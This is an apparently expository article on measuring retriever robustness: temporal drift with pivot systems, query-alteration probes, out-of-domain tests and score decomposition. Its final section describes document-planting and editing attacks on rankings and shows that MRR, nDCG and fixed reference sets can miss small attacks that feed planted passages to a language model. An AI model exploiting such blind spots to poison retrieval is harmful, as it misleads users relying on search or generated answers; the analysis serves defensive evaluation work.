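An operator with only the Qwen3 scores would see a model that had lost almost half its quality in six months. But BM25 learns nothing from training data, and it lost slightly more. Qwen3 was 15.6% behind BM25 in the first period and 10.7% behind in the last, so it gained a little ground. The delta is −0.156 − (−0.107), or about −0.05. (The official −0.047 comes from unrounded scores.)

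Qwen3 does not look fragile here under either assumption about harder data. Its score ended at 0.125, above the 0.118 it would have reached by falling in the same proportion as BM25's and the 0.098 it would have reached by losing the same 0.130 points. Its effect ratio of about 0.36 would normally indicate a less robust system, but Qwen3 started behind the pivot, so the smaller difference means it narrowed the gap.

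The middle period would have led to the opposite conclusion. By June to August, Qwen3 had lost 17% and BM25 13%, and the delta was +0.042. Wu and Yang report no significance tests, and a lead that reverses within three months may be mostly noise. BM25's own fall of 0.130 is harder to dismiss as noise. If each period had 100 independent test queries, as many as the first period's training set, the 95% interval for the difference between two periods would extend at most about 0.11 either way.

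Delta relative improvement has two definitions in the same paper. The official table uses the formula from Keller and his colleagues. In a separate table of monthly results, it is the system's relative change minus the pivot's. For Qwen3, that would give 0.452 − 0.481 = −0.029 instead of −0.047. The monthly table's effect ratio is also calculated differently, by dividing one relative change by the other. Comparing published values therefore requires checking which formula produced them.

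Wu and Yang don't explain why the scores halved, but their data offer a clue. For the training queries from the first period, the newest documents with a relevant label date from before March 2025. Papers added after that could only compete with the labelled answers. If the later periods followed the same pattern, unlabelled new papers would push scores down even for a perfect model. The system that used publication dates lost the least, which fits this explanation loosely. Its rule favours recent papers for some queries and older ones for others, however, and harder queries or fewer clicks could also have lowered the scores. (Wu and Yang also propose a weekly rule for updating the index from the growth and age of the collection, which requires no labels.)

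### Fixed questions and a new collection

*Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) removes one source of change by keeping the questions fixed. It uses 203 questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, taken from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. The researchers searched two copies of ten code repositories, one from October 2024 and one from October 2025. LangChain's repository lost two thirds of its documents in that year.

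The researchers had already split the answers into 640 key facts, and they used a language model, Cohere's Command A, to decide which documents in each copy supported which facts. All but one of the facts still had support in 2025, so 202 of the 203 questions remained fully answerable. But LangChain's repository supplied 24.8% of the supporting documents in 2025, down from 50.9% in 2024, as related projects such as LlamaIndex covered more of the same topics. For one question about a loading error, the number of supporting documents rose from 12 to 26, spread over six repositories. An evaluation that kept the 2024 labels would have had no label for most of these 26 documents.

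A question counts as "answerable" here if the collection still supports its original answer, because the test takes its key facts from the original answers. That answer may no longer be right for current software. Kuissi and colleagues acknowledge this problem for sources such as Wikipedia, where the answer itself can change, and suggest extracting new facts at each date.

The order of the retrieval models hardly changed between the two years. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Fourteen models make 91 pairs. For recall at 50, tau was 0.978, or one reversed pair. For α-nDCG@10, a version of nDCG that gives less credit for repeating a fact, it was 0.846, or seven reversed pairs. For the share of key facts covered by the top 20 results, it was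 0.692, or 14 reversed pairs.

The order of the models was stable, but 12 of the 14 lost α-nDCG@10 between the two years. An operator can therefore rely on old test data more when comparing a current model with a possible replacement than when tracking a single score.

The evidence for this from LongEval is mixed. In the 2025 web task, tau between the March and August orders was 0.893, but between the two scientific snapshots it was only 0.500, perhaps because the first snapshot had few test queries.

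### Does a shift affect both systems alike?

The pivot method assumes that a change in the data would affect the pivot and the monitored model equally if neither had a special weakness. The *Still Fresh?* results contradict this assumption. BM25 lost 18.0% of its α-nDCG@10, more than any of the 13 neural retrievers, whose median loss was 4.6%. The table shows the results of Keller's formula for five of the models, first with BM25 as the pivot and then with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

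| Retriever | 2024 | 2025 | Relative change | Delta, BM25 as pivot | Delta, Qwen3 4B as pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | 0.187 | 18.0% | 0 | +0.067 |
| GTE large v1.5 | 0.324 | 0.276 | 14.8% | −0.055 | +0.074 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.503 | 0.480 | 4.6% | −0.361 | +0.008 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.501 | 0.482 | 3.8% | −0.380 | 0 |
| Jina v4 | 0.408 | 0.417 | −2.2% | −0.440 | −0.051 |

GTE large v1.5's score fell more than any other neural retriever's, by about three times the median. With BM25 as the pivot, the model still appears to have improved, so an alarm based on the delta would not have gone off. With Qwen3 4B as the pivot, the same fall counts as a loss. A BM25 pivot can therefore hide a weak neural model when the new data are especially hard for word matching.

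Dismissing a falling score can also be a mistake, because the drop may reflect a real weakness in the model. When a new product name appears in queries, BM25 can match it as soon as a document contains it, but a dense retriever trained earlier may have no good vector for it. BM25 then holds steady while the dense retriever falls behind. Comparison with the pivot exposes this weakness, but the delta alone can't distinguish it from a change that merely suits word matching.

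A frozen dense retriever used as the pivot resembles the monitored model more closely than BM25 does, so ordinary changes in difficulty are more likely to cancel out. But if the retriever and the monitored model were both trained before the new term appeared, they will fail together and the delta will stay near 0. Using both BM25 and a frozen dense retriever as pivots helps with both problems. A model whose score falls relative to both pivots deserves a closer look, while one whose score falls only relative to BM25 may share its weakness with other dense models.

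A comparison that uses BM25 as the pivot depends on how BM25 is set up. In the 2025 scientific task, three teams' BM25 systems improved by 27%, 34% and 186% between the same two snapshots. The teams used different text fields and settings, and one took its candidates from CORE's own search results. In the web task, BM25 returned nothing for up to 73 queries, and the organisers left these out of the comparison. A dense retriever usually returns something for every query, so the excluded queries may include some where dense retrieval helped users most.

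A panel of systems can replace the single pivot. Cancellieri and colleagues also converted each system's score on a query into its standing among all the submitted systems on that query, then averaged the results. The BM25 system whose raw score almost tripled, from 0.102 to 0.292, had an average standing of 0.818 in the first snapshot and 0.836 in the second, so nearly all its apparent improvement disappeared. The system rankings at the two dates also agreed more closely, with tau rising from 0.500 to 0.587. An operator would have to keep several old systems running to do the same, and the result would still depend on which systems are in the panel.

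### Old and new models on old and new data

Pivots estimate the effect of the data indirectly. An operator who has kept the old model and the old documents, queries and labels can measure it directly by running every combination of old and new. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| New model | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The dashboard would show a fall from 0.60 to 0.50. The old model's score would also have fallen by 0.06, so that part of the drop comes from the data. The other 0.04 comes from switching to the new model. The release test did not show this loss because engineers ran it on old data, where the new model scored 0.02 higher. Restoring the old model would recover the 0.04 at once, but the remaining 0.06 would need another remedy or might reflect a harder task.

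The split depends on the order of the steps. Starting with the model instead gives a gain of 0.02 from the new model and a loss of 0.12 from the new data. The order matters because the new data lowers the old model's score by 0.06 points and the new model's by 0.12. That difference is the best evidence of fragility in the table, and finding it requires all four scores.

An operator can compare an unchanged model with a copy retrained on recent data. The difference between their scores on the new data is the ranking quality the operator loses by keeping the old model. A harder collection lowers both scores, so if retraining can't reverse a fall, the difference will be small. The LongEval 2025 results can't be used to measure this difference because no team submitted a retrieval model trained or fine-tuned on earlier snapshots.

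Swapping models gives a fair comparison only if assessors judge the top results of both. Otherwise, the evaluation will favour whichever model is more like the system that supplied the labelled documents. The operator can also separate the effects of documents and queries by changing one at a time, as *Still Fresh?* did with documents.

### Faults in the index and the pipeline

Rerunning the old model on the old data also checks the software. With the same settings, it should reproduce the archived score of 0.60. If it now scores 0.55, the cause can't be the model or the test data, so the operator should look for changes in the text processing, the index or the evaluation program. This check requires archiving the software versions and the old index as well as the documents.

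The search index is a likely culprit with dense retrievers because engineers compute the document vectors in advance. If they update the model that encodes queries but keep the old document vectors, the distances between the two may lose their meaning. The model can be excellent and the ranking almost random. Three checks catch most such faults before anyone retrains a model:

- Look up the labelled relevant documents in the index. The search can't return a document that is missing.
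- Encode a sample of documents again and compare the results with the stored vectors.
- Run some queries against every vector in the index and compare the results with those of the live search. Large services usually search approximately to save time, and a badly configured approximate search can miss close vectors.

A score that drops sharply and then recovers can also point to a fault. In LongEval 2025, the luyuHF run scored an nDCG@10 of 0.142 in March, 0.014 in May and 0.136 in August. A model rarely loses nine tenths of its quality and regains it three months later. In a second official table, which leaves out queries for which BM25 returned nothing, the May score is 0.165. Cancellieri and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The run may have contained results for only a few of the May queries, and the first table may have counted the rest as zeros. An operator could test this by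 plotting the share of queries that return no results.

Comparing metrics helps locate a fault in the pipeline. Wu and Yang's full-text BM25 system had an nDCG@10 of 0.330 on their development queries. When they added a local version of their date-based reordering, the score fell to 0.009. Recall at 1,000 stayed at 0.9245 because the rule only reordered candidates that BM25 had already found. They suspect that scores or weights were badly scaled. In general, a fall at the top of the ranking with unchanged recall suggests a fault in the reordering step, while a fall in recall suggests a fault in the index, the first retrieval step or the data.

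### A changed mix of queries

A model's average score can fall because the mix of queries changes, even if the model handles each type of query as well as before. Suppose a model scores 0.70 on short factual queries and 0.40 on long technical ones. If 80% of queries are factual, the average is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64. If the factual share drops to 60%, the average becomes 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.58, a drop of 0.06, or about 9%.

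Keller and colleagues found in 2023 that BM25's bpref on the first LongEval snapshots rose from 0.292 in June 2022 to 0.315 in July, using separate test queries for each month. In their 2024 analysis, which used only the 124 queries common to all snapshots, bpref was 0.314 in both months. The rise therefore seems to come from the change in queries rather than better search results, although a difference of 0.023 is also small enough to be chance in samples of this size.

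To separate the two effects, let w be a type's share of the queries and m the model's average score on it, with 1 and 2 for the dates. The overall score is the sum of w × m over all types, and its change splits exactly into two parts:

- Mix effect = the sum over types of (w₂ − w₁) × (m₁ + m₂) ÷ 2
- Within-type effect = the sum over types of (m₂ − m₁) × (w₁ + w₂) ÷ 2

For one type, adding the two products gives w₂m₂ − w₁m₁, because the cross terms cancel. In the example, the mix effect accounts for the whole fall of 0.06. Suppose the score on factual queries also drops, from 0.70 to 0.66. The new average is 0.556, which is 0.084 below the old one. The mix effect is −0.2 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.40 = −0.056, and the within-type effect is −0.04 × 0.7 = −0.028, so a third of the fall comes from worse performance on factual queries.

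A change in the query mix can also make the average fall while the model improves. If scores rise from 0.70 to 0.72 on factual queries and from 0.40 to 0.42 on technical ones while the mix moves from 80/20 to 60/40, the average falls from 0.64 to 0.60. The opposite case, in which the mix hides a decline, is more dangerous for monitoring. If the mix moves from 60/40 to 80/20 while the scores fall from 0.70 to 0.64 and from 0.40 to 0.34, the average stays at 0.58, and an alarm on the overall score would miss a loss of 0.06 on both types of query.

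A simple safeguard is to report a second average alongside the live one, with fixed weights such as last year's share of each type of question. This second average is a better guide to whether the model has changed, but the live one is still useful because it better reflects what users now experience. If more people ask hard questions, average results get worse even though the model is as good as before, and the operator may still want to improve it.

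The split depends on how the operator defines the types. With broad types, a change inside one of them, such as technical queries moving from familiar software to new software, counts as a within-type loss. With very narrow types, each contains too few queries for a reliable score. By the earlier standard error formula, a type with 50 queries has a 95% interval of about ±0.11. The operator should choose the types before looking at the scores, because trying enough groupings will usually produce one that appears to explain the fall. Monthly checks on many types also need a test designed for repeated measurement. Types that didn't exist at the first date have no earlier score, so the operator should report their queries separately.

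## What do altered queries and unfamiliar data reveal?

Scores over time are hard to interpret because many things can change at once. A query probe changes only the wording of the query, so if the meaning stays the same, a drop in ranking quality must come from how the system handles the new wording. Tests on unfamiliar data change more, so interpreting their results requires some measure of how hard the new data are.

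### How to build a query probe

An evaluator starts with queries that already have relevance labels and applies one kind of alteration to each. The search system ranks the same documents for both versions, and the evaluator compares the two scores query by query. Most alterations involve a random choice, such as which letter to change, so evaluators usually repeat the test with several random seeds to vary those choices.

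Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, based their alterations on how people vary their queries. They used UQV100, a collection in which crowdworkers read a short description of something they might want to know and wrote a query for it. Each description produced 57.7 different queries on average. The researchers sorted pairs of these queries by how they differed, then wrote ten programs that make similar changes.

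*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* adapts these programs to alter queries in five ways. The examples below come from its tests on Natural Questions, a set of real questions with answers in Wikipedia. The last column shows the share of altered queries that Penha and her colleagues accepted as valid in their own tests, which used two other query sets.

| Alteration | Original query | What changes | Accepted as valid in 2021 |
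|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | who is the leader of the ontario pc party | "party" becomes "paryt" | 91–100% |
| Reordering | who plays the doc in back to the future | "plays" and "back" trade places | 100% (assumed) |
| Synonym | when did the apple iphone se come out | "come out" becomes "arriving out" | 36–63% |
| Paraphrase | why does king from tekken wear a mask | the question becomes a title about "the King of Tekken" | 47–60% |
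| Removal of stopwords | where does the donkey talk in the bible | only "donkey talk bible" remains | 86–99.5% |

Stopwords are very common words such as "the" and "does". The synonyms come either from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, or from a list of word vectors, from which the program picks the nearest word. One program paraphrases the query by translating it into another language and back, and another uses a language model trained on pairs of equivalent questions.

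These alterations cover only some of the ways real queries vary. In the UQV100 sample, 57% of the differences between two queries for the same description did not change the meaning. The other 43% made the query broader or narrower, or moved it to another aspect of the subject.

### Does the label still apply?

If an alteration changes what the user is looking for, the old label no longer applies, and a model that returns different documents may be right to do so. Penha and colleagues found that one of their programs turned "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy". Another reduced a question about what to do for bad breath to "if i had a".

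The researchers read 1,371 pairs of original and altered queries. They accepted an altered query if it kept the meaning and differed from the original in the intended way. Fewer than 38% of the queries altered with WordNet synonyms passed. Some rejected queries kept their meaning but were exact copies of the original, which some programs produce when they find nothing to change.

Invalid queries bias the drop rate upward if their meaning has changed and downward if they are exact copies of the originals. Suppose that 40% of the altered queries are valid and lose 10% of their score, 40% have changed their meaning and lose 50%, and 20% are exact copies and lose nothing. If all the queries started with similar scores, the overall drop rate would be 0.4 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 24%, more than twice the 10% drop for valid queries.

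Replacing invalid queries with the originals, as Penha and colleagues did in their main table, avoids the inflation but shrinks the average loss, because the restored queries add no loss. WordNet gave them valid synonyms for only 16 of 43 queries in one set. An average loss of 0.10 on those 16 would appear as a loss of 0.04 over all 43. The drop rate on the valid queries alone is easier to interpret, as long as the evaluator also reports how many queries were valid.

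Penha and colleagues accepted nearly all misspelled and reordered queries without reading them. Such changes usually preserve a query's meaning, but swapping the city names in "flights from London to Paris" reverses the journey, and one wrong letter turns "boat" into "coat".

The main text of *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* describes no check that the altered queries kept their meaning. Two of its examples are doubtful, because "arriving out" isn't English and "the King of Tekken" may refer to someone else, since King is a character in the Tekken games. Each synonym query came from one of the two methods, chosen at random, which had pass rates of 37% and 63% in the 2021 check on queries for the MS MARCO collection. If similar rates applied, about half the synonym queries would be invalid. The reported losses for synonyms are therefore less certain than those for misspellings,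 and they could be too high or too low, because exact copies lower the drop rate and changed meanings raise it.

An operator can check whether the alterations are valid by having two people review a random sample. For each pair of original and altered queries, the reviewers decide whether a document that satisfied one would satisfy the other. They should do this before seeing the rankings or scores, because knowing the results would tempt them to reject alterations on which the model performed poorly.

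Missing labels could account for some of the measured losses, because an altered query may bring up good documents that no assessor has seen. To test this, Penha and colleagues counted the labelled documents in the top ten before and after altering the queries. The number rose by 4.3% on one set of queries and 0.4% on the other, so missing labels are unlikely to explain the losses, which averaged about 20% of nDCG@10 across seven rankers of the time.

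When the first retrieval step received the original query and only the reranker received the altered one, the average loss fell from about 20% to 9%. Roughly half the loss therefore depended on the first step, where retraining the reranker would not help.

### How much current retrievers lose

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* tested eight dense retrievers on four datasets, using all five alterations and five random seeds. Contriever and BGE-M3 are smaller models with an architecture like BERT's. The other six are built on large language models and receive a short description of the task with each query. Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose, while ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed specialise in queries that require reasoning. The table shows the approximate drop rates in nDCG@10 on MS MARCO.

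| Alteration | Retrievers | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Contriever | 42% |
| Misspelling | BGE-M3 | 17% |
| Misspelling | Qwen3, Linq, GTE | 6–12% |
| Misspelling | DIVER, ReasonEmbed | 27% |
| Synonym | all eight | 22–27% |
| Paraphrase | all eight | 13–20% |
| Removal of stopwords | all eight | 3–10% |

Each misspelling changed a single word of more than three letters. On the original queries, Contriever scored 40.7 out of 100, only slightly below Qwen3's 43.7. A 42% loss would bring Contriever to about 24, while Qwen3's smaller loss would leave it with at least 38. An operator who compared only the original scores would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

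Within one family of models, larger models seem to be less fragile. On Natural Questions, misspellings lowered the score of the smallest Qwen3 retriever, which has 0.6 billion parameters, by 17.4%, and the score of the 8-billion-parameter version by 10.1%.

Which models lose the most depends on how the query is altered. On Natural Questions, Contriever lost the most from misspellings, about 24%, but it lost only about 3% when two words were swapped, less than several of the larger models. BGE-M3 lost the most when stopwords were removed, about 20% on Natural Questions and 16% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles.

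The researchers tested one explanation for the sensitivity to word order. Most large language models process text from left to right, so each word's representation depends only on the words before it, and a swap affects every word that follows. GTE, which can use the words on both sides, was relatively stable. But when the researchers converted the smallest Qwen3 retriever to process text in both directions and trained it further on MS MARCO, it did not become consistently more robust. They suspect the conversion needs much more training than they gave it.

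The study's error bars show how much the results vary with the random seed, which determines the letter or word that changes, but not how much they would vary with other queries. To estimate that, an evaluator has to resample the queries, keeping each original together with its altered version. On FiQA, a set of 648 questions about finance, the results varied enough between seeds alone to obscure the differences between models.

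### Why the same edit does more damage to short queries

A short query has fewer other words to compensate for a damaged word. In one example from Penha and colleagues, "what is theraderm used for", only the product name identifies the topic. When a program changed the name to "thrraderm", BERT's nDCG@10 fell from a perfect 1.00 to zero.

A simple model shows how the effect shrinks with length. Suppose each of a query's n words has its own vector of length 1, the vectors are at right angles to one another, and the query's vector is their sum. If an alteration replaces one word with an unrelated one, the old and new queries share n − 1 words. Each sum has length √n, and the product of the two sums is n − 1, so:

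- Cosine similarity of the old and new query = (n − 1) ÷ n

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for an exact match. The similarity is 0.67 for three words, 0.83 for six and 0.94 for eighteen. In real retrievers, words influence one another and some carry much more weight than others, so the formula is only an illustration.

The measured losses were generally larger on datasets with shorter queries. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, paraphrasing the queries lowered ranking quality by 13–20% on MS MARCO, where the average query has 6.0 words, but by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where the average is 17.6. Natural Questions, with 9.2 words per query, fell in between. The datasets also differ in subject and style, so query length is probably not the only cause.

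Penha and colleagues suggested the same explanation for their finding that misspellings lowered nDCG@10 by an average of 0.25 points on queries averaging 5.5 words, but by only 0.08 on queries averaging 10.5. Much of that difference arises because the longer queries had lower scores to begin with, so they had less room to fall. For BERT, swapping two neighbouring letters reduced the score by 35% on the short queries and 32% on the long ones.

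A drop rate measured on one set of queries is therefore a poor standard for another. If users start writing longer questions and the operator draws new probe queries from the logs, the drop rate may fall even though the model has not changed. The operator can avoid this by keeping the probe queries fixed or reporting the drop rate separately for short and long queries.

### When an altered query scores higher

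Some alterations to queries raise the ranking score. In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026) tested four retrievers on altered queries from BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning. They replaced one to three words with WordNet synonyms, inserted one or two unrelated words, paraphrased the queries, and made them longer or shorter. They report retention, the altered score divided by the original score, which equals 1 minus the drop rate.

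| Retriever | Original nDCG@10 | With synonyms | Retention | With unrelated words | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Qwen2 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 1.05 | 24.3 | 1.04 |
| ReasonIR | 24.1 | 18.7 | 0.78 | 19.8 | 0.82 |

BGE, a small dense retriever, kept 98–99% of its score under every alteration. E5-Mistral, a larger one, kept 94% when the queries contained unrelated words.

GTE-Qwen2's gain of 1.2 points may be chance, and the researchers give no error bars that would help rule this out. BRIGHT has almost 1,400 queries. If the difference between a query's two scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for the average difference would extend about 1.1 points either way, which is almost as large as the gain. Low scores also make gains more likely, because a query that scores 0 can rise but can't fall.

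If the gain is real, the original wording was not the best one for finding the labelled documents. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some alterations happen to add useful search terms. Penha and colleagues had found something similar in 2021. If they could always have picked the best version of each query, the average nDCG@10 would have risen by 0.08 on one set and 0.06 on the other. (Picking the best of several noisy scores always produces some gain, so these figures overstate the effect.)

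A gain can also come from incomplete labels. BRIGHT has only a few labelled documents for most queries, while most of its collections contain tens of thousands of documents. If the original query ranked a good but unlabelled document first and the altered query replaced it with a labelled one, the score would rise with no benefit to the user. An evaluator can look for this by counting the labelled documents in the top ten before and after the alteration, and by reading some of the unlabelled ones.

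Averaging can also hide losses, because gains on other queries cancel them out. If a fifth of the queries lose 0.5 points each and another fifth gain 0.5, the drop rate is zero, although two in five users see very different results for what they would consider the same request. Reports should therefore give the share of queries that lost and the share that gained alongside the drop rate.

### Do reasoning-oriented retrievers break more easily?

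Both 2026 studies found that training for reasoning does not protect a retriever against changes in wording, but they differ on how much worse the specialised models are. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, all eight models lost 22–27% on MS MARCO when words were replaced with synonyms, so ReasonIR and GTE were at most 5 percentage points apart. On BRIGHT, Abdallah and colleagues found that ReasonIR lost 22% while GTE gained 5%, a gap of 27 points.

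The length of the queries may explain GTE's result but not ReasonIR's. The average BRIGHT query is 92 to 819 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, depending on the task, so three synonyms should hardly matter. Yet ReasonIR, which was designed for this kind of query, lost about as much as the retrievers did on MS MARCO's six-word queries.

Abdallah and colleagues think that ReasonIR's training on carefully structured queries made it sensitive to queries that don't fit the expected pattern. A faulty test could produce the same result, for example if the program that altered the queries also removed line breaks or left out the task description. The evaluator could rule this out by sending unaltered queries through the same program and checking that the score stays at 24.1.

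The two studies overlap too little to settle the question. Only the BRIGHT study altered BRIGHT queries, and only the other study tested misspellings, on which DIVER and ReasonEmbed did much worse than the general-purpose models. Testing misspellings on BRIGHT and checked synonyms on both benchmarks would show whether the weakness comes from the models or the datasets.

### Unfamiliar data

Specialised models also lose quality on tasks unlike those they were built for. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* compares BM25 and the eight dense retrievers on 30 datasets from four benchmarks. BEIR covers a wide range of subjects and tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus has difficult questions and very long web pages. The table shows average nDCG@10 out of 100 for six of the nine systems.

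| Retriever | MS MARCO (3 datasets) | BEIR (13) | BRIGHT (12) | BrowseComp-Plus (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.2 | 42.0 | 14.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 22.7 | 19.4 |
| GTE | 64.4 | 62.8 | 23.3 | 17.6 |
| ReasonIR | 53.3 | 52.7 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| DIVER | 54.5 | 53.5 | 29.0 | 17.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 55.2 | 48.3 | 37.9 | 16.5 |

Every system scores much lower on BRIGHT than on BEIR, so the drop mainly reflects harder questions. Comparing systems on the same benchmark is more useful. ReasonEmbed and the Qwen3 retriever both build on the Qwen3 language models, but ReasonEmbed scores 67% higher on BRIGHT and 26% lower on BEIR. The researchers call the loss on BEIR a "specialization tax".

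Some of the losses are severe. On Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question, ReasonEmbed scores 48.5, compared with 76.9 for BM25 and between 81.0 and 90.2 for the other dense retrievers. An operator who chose ReasonEmbed for its BRIGHT score would get worse results on this task than with BM25.

General-purpose models also perform poorly on some collections. On Touché-2020, a collection of arguments on controversial topics, BM25 scores 44.4, while the best dense retriever scores 35.7. It is also hard to know which data are unfamiliar to a model. The dense retrievers do best on Wikipedia collections, and the researchers suggest the reason is that so much training data comes from Wikipedia.

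### Separating the model from the difficulty of the data

The study also uses a linear mixed-effects model, a statistical method that estimates several influences on a score at once. In simplified form, it treats each query's score as a sum:

- Score = overall average + strength of the retriever + effect of the data type + how well the retriever suits that type + difficulty of the dataset + difficulty of the query + noise

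The difficulty of a dataset or a query is the same for every retriever. The researchers averaged over these difficulties to estimate what each retriever would score on a typical dataset of a given type. They ran this analysis three times, dividing the data once by task, once by query type and once by document source.

Averaged over the 11 tasks, the three general-purpose models have estimated scores of 47.9 to 49.1, the three reasoning models 38.6 to 42.5, and BM25 30.4. The effect of the document source varies a lot between retrievers, and no source is clearly harder for all of them. This variation is another reason not to rely on a single pivot system.

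Some of the estimates are misleading, however. ReasonEmbed's estimated score on documents from online communities is 4.5, which the researchers treat as its greatest weakness. But ReasonEmbed scores at least 35.5 on each of the study's nine datasets of such documents.

The discrepancy arises because the datasets differ greatly in size. ReasonEmbed is 41 points behind GTE on Quora, which has 10,000 queries, and 18 points behind on FiQA, which has 648. It is between 16 and 23 points ahead on the seven StackExchange datasets in BRIGHT, which have 749 queries in total. Averaged over all these queries, ReasonEmbed is 35.7 points behind, almost exactly the difference between the two models' estimated scores (40.3 − 4.5 = 35.8). But each dataset counts about equally toward the general level of the estimates, so that level is much lower than the scores on Quora. In effect, the method takes a gap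 that comes mostly from Quora, an easy dataset, and subtracts it from a level set mostly by hard datasets.

The formula assumes that a dataset is equally hard for every retriever after accounting for the type of data. ReasonEmbed violates this assumption because it does well on some datasets and poorly on others of the same type. This may also explain its estimates of 0.2 on requests for instructions and 0.8 on requests for advice, which the study calls a "near-complete failure". Anyone who uses this kind of formula for monitoring should compare its estimates with the raw scores, since there is reason to distrust any that fall outside the range of those scores.

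### A larger and stranger pool of candidates

Data can also be unfamiliar because new documents have been added to the old ones. In *LRanker*, Feng, Lei and colleagues (2026) propose LRanker, a ranker built on a small language model, and compare it with other systems, including the larger RankLLaMA. They trained the systems on MS MARCO passages, then added irrelevant candidates (films, toys and other products from three more datasets) while keeping the queries and correct answers the same. A film title is very unlikely to answer a web query, so missing labels are less of a problem here than in most tests with new documents.

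| Ranker | nDCG@10, original pool | nDCG@10, mixed pool | Drop rate | MRR, original pool | MRR, mixed pool | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRanker | 54.80 | 49.03 | 10.5% | 49.28 | 46.40 | 5.8% |
| RankLLaMA | 52.22 | 46.91 | 10.2% | 48.83 | 44.04 | 9.8% |

LRanker is clearly the more robust of the two models by MRR, but they lose about the same amount by nDCG@10. Each query has one correct answer, so both metrics depend only on that answer's position. When the answer slips from rank 1 to 2, the reciprocal rank falls by 0.50 and nDCG@10 by 0.37. When it slips from rank 10 to 11, the reciprocal rank without a cutoff falls by only 0.01, while nDCG@10 falls from 0.29 to zero. LRanker's results would make sense if most of its losses came from answers near the bottom of the top ten.

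A second test, which added only shopping products to the passages, shows how noisy these figures are. LRanker's MRR fell by 0.27 points, or 0.55%, which Feng and colleagues present as a sign of robustness. But MRR rose for two baselines, from 33.29 to 33.74 for Contriever and from 28.59 to 29.59 for RankBERT. Both score each candidate separately, so adding candidates can lower the correct answer's rank but can't raise it. Something else must have changed between the two runs, and its effect on the baselines was larger than LRanker's loss.

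Losses also grow with the size of the pool. In a recommendation task, the researchers added random products to expand the pool from 6.8 million to 48 million. LRanker lost about 25% of its MRR, and Tiger, a competing recommender, lost about 50%. Any ranker normally loses some quality as its pool grows, so an operator needs a comparison system to tell whether a loss is unusually large.

### Why drops should be reported by type

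The average loss over several alterations depends on which ones the evaluator includes. On Natural Questions, Contriever loses 24% to misspellings and 3% to reordering, and the average of 13.5% is far from both. Adding a second reordering test with the same 3% loss would lower the average to 10% without any change in the model.

The causes and remedies differ as well. A large loss to misspellings may call for a spelling corrector or training on misspelt queries, neither of which would help much with synonyms. A large loss on a new collection may require training data from that collection. An average doesn't show which remedy to try. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* recommends testing at least one change to the spelling, one to the wording and one attack through the documents, and reporting each result separately for each dataset. Its results support this, since ReasonIR was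 among the hardest models to attack with planted documents even though its specialised training gave it no general advantage on altered queries.

If an operator needs a single number, it should reflect how often each alteration occurs in real use:

- Expected loss from an alteration = share of live queries with that alteration × its drop rate

If 10% of queries contained a spelling error and would otherwise score about average, a model with Contriever's drop rate on MS MARCO would lose about 4.2% of its overall score. Models with the general-purpose retrievers' drop rates would lose 0.6–1.2%. A rarer alteration with the same drop rate would lower the overall score less. The share of queries with each alteration changes over time, so the operator needs to keep a separate drop rate for each one to update the total loss.

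## Which attacks on rankings do the metrics catch, and which do they miss?

Typing errors can occur in any query, but an attacker chooses which queries to affect and may want to raise only one document. MRR and nDCG fall sharply when an attack pushes relevant documents down on many queries, but hardly change when it affects few queries or leaves the best document in first place.

### The arithmetic of a small attack

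If the right answer is at rank 1 and an attacker's document enters at rank 3, the reciprocal rank is still 1. But a user may read the attacker's document, and a language model given the top five passages may base its answer on it.

The reciprocal rank changes only if a planted document lands above the first relevant one. If the first relevant document was at rank r and k planted documents land above it:

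- Loss of reciprocal rank = 1/r − 1/(r + k)

A planted document that pushes the right answer down one place lowers the query's reciprocal rank by 0.5 if the answer was at rank 1, 0.17 if it was at rank 2 and 0.03 if it was at rank 5. An attack that does this to the top-ranked answer on 1% of queries therefore lowers MRR by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. With a sample of 1,000 queries, the 95% interval for MRR extends about 0.025 either way, five times the loss. nDCG@10 is no better at detecting this attack. If each query has one relevant document, nDCG@10 falls by 0.37 on each affected query, or 0.0037 on average across all queries.

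A fixed reference set avoids the noise of drawing new queries, but it can reveal an attack only if it contains affected queries. If the attack affects a share p of live queries, the chance that n randomly chosen queries include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack on one query in 10,000 and a reference set of 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that the set contains no affected queries and its MRR stays exactly the same.

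The metrics also don't measure what a planted document contains. At the same rank, a dull page and a page containing a dangerous lie affect the score equally, because neither has a relevance label.

### Types of attack and how researchers score them

Liu and colleagues divide attacks by the step they target. Some bring a document into the set of candidates, and others raise the rank of a document already there. The survey also separates white-box attackers, who have full access to the model's parameters, from black-box attackers, who can only send queries and look at the results.

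| Attack | What the attacker controls | Intended result | Usual measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted documents | New documents in the collection | They appear in the results | Share of queries with a planted document in the top k |
| Edited documents | The text of an existing document | It rises in the ranking | Ranks gained, or share of edited documents that rise |
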